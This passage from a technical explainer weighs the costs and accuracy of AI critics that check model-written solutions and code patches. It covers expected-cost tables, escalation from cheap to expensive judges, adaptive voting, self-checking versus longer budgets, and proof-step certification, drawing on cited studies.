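
### When flawed solutions are rare

Suppose that accepting a wrong patch costs $20 and rejecting a correct one costs $5. The formula then gives these expected costs per patch.

| Setting | 16.7% of patches wrong | 1% of patches wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, accept everything | $3.34 | $0.20 |
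| Opus 5.5, low | $2.53 | $0.46 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | $1.91 | $0.47 |
| Opus 5.5, high | $1.88 | $0.49 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | $2.85 | $0.44 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | $2.96 | $1.12 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | $2.18 | $0.68 |

When 16.7% of patches are wrong, every setting beats accepting all patches, and high effort is the best choice for both models. When 1% are wrong, every setting is worse than accepting all patches. Opus at medium effort would then reject about 5.7 correct patches and 0.5 wrong ones per 100. With these costs, it is worth running only if more than about 3.5% of patches are wrong. A much larger M would lower this threshold, so a critic can still make sense for rare errors that do serious damage.

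Haiku at medium effort is a bad choice in both columns because it raises so many false alarms. It beats Haiku at low effort only if a miss is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm.

How much a critic improves the share of correct solutions also depends on how many were flawed to begin with. Shen and colleagues calculate that 83.3% of patches would be correct with no reviewer, compared with 90.9% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort. If half the patches were wrong, Opus would raise the share from 50% to 66.6%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. They measured it for 37 open models on nine benchmarks, scoring verdicts on whole solutions.

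Gains were largest when the critic came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked its own work. Stronger models did not gain more from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while solving, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Changing the critic's family may therefore be a cheaper way to improve results than raising its effort, though they did not compare the two.

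Operators who can't quantify the harm of a miss can instead fix a limit on false alarms, as Nie and colleagues did, and choose the setting that detects the most flawed solutions within that limit and their token budget. The limit still implies a judgment about how serious misses are relative to false alarms, but operators can often base it on how many rejected solutions their staff have time to reread.

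### Escalating only the doubtful cases

With a single setting, the critic spends as much on an obviously sound solution as on a doubtful one. Escalation starts with a cheap critique and pays for an expensive one only if the first leaves doubt. If the cheap critique costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e of solutions goes on to the second stage, then:

price per solution = c₁ + e × c₂

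This costs less than using the expensive critic on everything only if e is below 1 − c₁ ÷ c₂.

FlexiVe, a critic from Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, uses split votes as the sign of doubt. It works on step-level verdicts:

1. The critic writes k short critiques of the whole solution, each naming the first wrong step or finding none.
2. The software divides the count of the most common verdict by k, treating nearly matching step numbers as the same.
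3. If this agreement ratio reaches a set threshold, the software keeps the common verdict.
4. Otherwise, the critic writes k ÷ 8 long critiques, with a minimum of one, and the verdict comes from those.

With eight short critiques and a threshold of 0.75, a solution would need six matching verdicts to avoid escalation. Skipping the thinking phase cut a critique to between 1/27 and 1/40 of its usual length, so eight short critiques use 20% to 30% as many output tokens as one long critique. The method therefore uses fewer tokens than giving every solution a long critique only if fewer than 70% to 80% of solutions escalate. Only 39% to 56% of the objections in an untrained model's short critiques were right on the GSM8K and MATH parts of ProcessBench, so Zhong and colleagues trained the short mode by reinforcement learning. On the MATH part, FlexiVe with eight short critiques had a higher F1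 than their baseline and used about a third as many tokens.

Another sign of doubt is the critic's stated confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV costs 0.36% as much per judgement as GPT-6 Astra at low effort. If JEV's confidence was below a threshold, the software passed the case to GPT-6. The task was mostly choosing the better of two responses, which is easier than finding an error.

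The researchers fixed the threshold before testing. On 1,610 new pairs, the software escalated 31%, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of its cost. The saving depended heavily on the workload. The software escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench but 65% on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness and where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 12 points. In a later test on two new sets of correctness problems, it escalated 74% and matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost.

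JEV's weak areas were mathematics, code and logic, where a judge has to derive the verdict rather than find it in the text. Critics of solutions mostly work in these areas, so their savings are likely to be nearer a quarter than three fifths. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes the extreme case, in which the fast judge is close to guessing, the software has to escalate 90% to 100% of cases, and the first stage saves nothing.

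Escalating only when the cheap judge has low confidence also misses the cases where it is confidently wrong. JEV's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones less well when the wrong response was written in a more impressive style (AUROC 0.76, compared with 0.84 for pairs in matching styles). Escalating on split votes has the same weakness, because critics that share a mistake agree on it and the software never escalates the case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that combinations starting with a cheap model cost less than half as much as the best single judge on seven test sets, but accuracy rose by at most 3.7 points, in a case where the single judge was weak.

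### Which verdicts to escalate

Escalating a cheap critic's acceptances has a different effect from escalating its rejections. For example, in the code-review data, Haiku at high effort and Opus at medium both rejected 22 of the 55 wrong patches. Haiku alone rejected another 5, and Opus alone another 7.

Suppose Haiku reviews every patch and Opus reviews those that Haiku accepts. Together they would catch 34 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus alone. If 16.7% of patches are wrong, Haiku would send about 82% of all patches to Opus, and the average price per patch would be about 8.6 cents, a little less than the 9.5 cents for Opus alone. But the pair would reject 4 to 6 of the 35 correct patches, compared with 2 for Opus alone.

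If Opus instead reviewed only the patches that Haiku rejected, and its verdict stood, the price would fall to about 2.5 cents. But the pair would catch only 22 wrong patches, fewer than either model alone, because Opus could overturn Haiku's rejections but not add any. This arrangement suits an operator whose main problem is false alarms. If a miss costs $20 and a false alarm $5, the expected cost is $1.84 to $2.07 when Opus checks acceptances, $2.03 to $2.27 when it checks rejections, and $1.91 when it works alone, so escalation has no clear advantage. These estimates assume that the patches sent to Opus cost as much to review as its average patch.

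### Deciding when to stop asking

An operator can save calls in a majority vote by running the critiques one at a time and stopping once the result can't change. With five critiques, that happens as soon as three verdicts match. If each critique is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, this takes 3.3 calls on average, and 4.0 if each is right 65% of the time. The operator has to wait longer, because the calls no longer run in parallel.

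Hu and colleagues tested a more selective method in *VSTRESS*. Their controller uses labelled examples to estimate how much each remaining critic's verdict would add to those already collected. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from this estimate and divides the result by the price of the call. It stops when its confidence in the answer is high enough or when no remaining call is worth its price. In the second case, it can abstain.

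They compared three ways of spending about 5,120 calls.

| Method | Calls per item | Items judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per item | 1.00 | 5,120 | 60.5% |
| Five calls per item | 5.00 | 1,024 | 63.8% |
| Adaptive calls | 3.42 | 1,497 | 65.4% |

The adaptive method beat making five calls on every item while using a third fewer calls. But one call per item covered more than three times as many items with accuracy only 4.9 points lower, so an operator with a long queue might prefer it. The evidence for all three methods is thin because Hu and colleagues relied mainly on simulated mistakes. When they ran real critics, five calls scored 80.2% with largely independent mistakes and 72.2% with shared ones, at nearly the same cost.

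### A longer first attempt as the baseline

Having a model check its answer may seem useful only because its first attempt was too short. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that solved problems and then checked its own answers. When checking, the model had to construct at least two tests of its answer and change the answer only if a test failed. A separate classifier predicted which answers were worth checking. The researchers scored final answers, not whether the model located an error.

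| Policy on MATH-500 | Correct answers | Tokens per problem | Correct answers changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt (limit 4,096 tokens) | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| Short attempt, always checked | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Short attempt, checked selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| Longer attempt (limit 8,192 tokens) | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |

Selective checking was the best use of a second call, but doubling the first call's token limit did about as well with 28% fewer tokens. Many attempts under the lower limit had run out of tokens. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the higher limit used slightly fewer tokens on average (1,157 against 1,180), because fewer attempts needed a follow-up call to extract an answer.

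Checking finished work did little good. Of the 1,319 GSM8K attempts, 1,281 finished within the limit, and checking them lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. The other 38 hit the limit, and checking raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. A classifier that used only simple signals, such as whether the attempt had hit its limit, did nearly as well as one built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

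Dip and colleagues conclude that operators should tune the first budget before adding a checking stage, and the same order makes sense for critics. Anyone who finds that a second critique helps should also try a higher cap or effort setting on the first, particularly if some critiques end without a verdict. The experiment does not show that a longer first critique would work better than a second one, and critics that reach a confident wrong verdict may gain nothing from a larger budget.

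### Checking proofs or drawing more solutions

An operator who controls the solver can instead use the critic's budget to generate more solutions and see whether they agree. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Theoria, a system two of them had developed earlier. One model rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or the problem's own terms. Other models judge the steps, a filter removes pedantic objections, and the system may attempt repairs. It then certifies the answer or declines to give one.

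On 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with open models in every role, the system used an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for drawing one solution. It also used 71,628 input tokens, compared with 795, because its judges read a lot of text. One run of the system therefore uses about as many output tokens as 8 solutions, and about as many total tokens as 19.

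The rival method drew 8 solutions and gave an answer only if all 8 agreed. It answered 35 of the 100 questions and got 29 right, or 82.9%. Theoria ran three times on the same questions and certified 105 of its 300 attempts, also 35%, and 92 of those were right, or 87.6%. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so these results don't show that either method is more accurate.

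Drawing more solutions gave mixed results. With 19 solutions and blank responses counted as disagreement, the unanimous answers covered 28% of the questions and were right 82.1% of the time. With 30 solutions and blanks ignored, unanimous answers covered 41% and were right 92.7% of the time, but this method used 57% more tokens than Theoria, and two of the 41 answers were based on only three or four responses.

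Verification helped most where the solver was often wrong. On GPQA, where 56.3% of first answers were right, certification improved accuracy by 31 points on the questions the system answered. On AIME, where 48.9% were right, the gain was 46 points, though from only 19 certified answers. On 100 MATH-500 problems, where 93% to 97% were right, the gain was at most 4.8 points and the system left 13% to 27% of attempts unanswered. Gupta and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on few answers can be useful when wrong answers have serious consequences, but they say their experiments don't establish an advantage over voting.

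The expected-cost formula shows how costly a wrong answer must be for certification to be worthwhile. Let U be the cost of leaving a problem unanswered, and ignore the token price. On GPQA, certification reduces wrong answers from 43.7% of attempts to 4.3%, a drop of 39.4 points, but leaves 65% unanswered. It therefore has the lower expected cost if a wrong answer costs more than 65 ÷ 39.4, or about 1.7, times U. On MATH-500 with the same models, it prevents only 2 wrong answers per 100 attempts and leaves 13.3 unanswered, so a wrong answer has to cost nearly 7 times U.

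Theoria used much of its budget before the judging stage. In a separate run on 100 problems, 12 attempts crashed, and 67 of the other 88 ended while the system was still rewriting the solution into steps. When only the rewriting model was changed, from Qwen3-14B to GPT-OSS-20B, the share of certified answers rose from 14.5% to 30.0%. An operator who treats every decline as a rejected solution would think the critic was strict, and might pay for more reasoning when the problem is in the software around it.

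Unlike a vote, Theoria also returns a checked argument. The value of that argument is uncertain, because a GPT-family model accepted only 67.6% of the 105 certified chains when it audited them without seeing the answer key. It rejected 25 chains whose answers were right. No human checked these audits.

### What to measure before fixing a budget

The formula needs both error rates at every setting under consideration. Published rates are a poor substitute for local ones, which an operator can get by running every setting on the same labelled solutions. The share of flawed solutions needs a different sample, drawn at random from the real stream. If 1% of solutions are flawed, a random 100 would contain about one, which is enough to show that errors are rare but not to measure a miss rate. Shen and colleagues' approach avoids this problem by measuring the error rates on a sample with many flawed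 solutions, then weighting them by the share found in the real stream.

Running the critic usually costs less than producing the labels. The 270 Opus reviews in the code-review study cost $23.30 and the 270 Haiku reviews cost $1.23, while the labels required written rules, several AI coders and the three researchers' time. Small samples also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Two rejections among 35 correct patches are compatible with a rate from about 2% to 19%. At $5 per false alarm, that range changes the expected cost by about 70 cents per patch, roughly nine times the price difference between Opus at low and high effort. Adding more labelled correct solutions may therefore help in choosing a budget more than comparing prices more precisely.

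Repeated runs show how much of a difference between settings is noise and whether a vote could help. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 Opus reviews at high effort for $3.07. No verdict changed, but with so few repeats, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

The cost per solution should be calculated from the tokens the critic actually used, including failed runs, retries and any follow-up call, not from the configured limit. Escalation also requires a threshold. Li and colleagues found that choosing it from the average result on about 100 labelled cases carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it from the lower end of the confidence interval cut that risk to about 5%. They set thresholds on one group of cases and tested them on another, and an operator can do the same by holding back part of the labelled sample.
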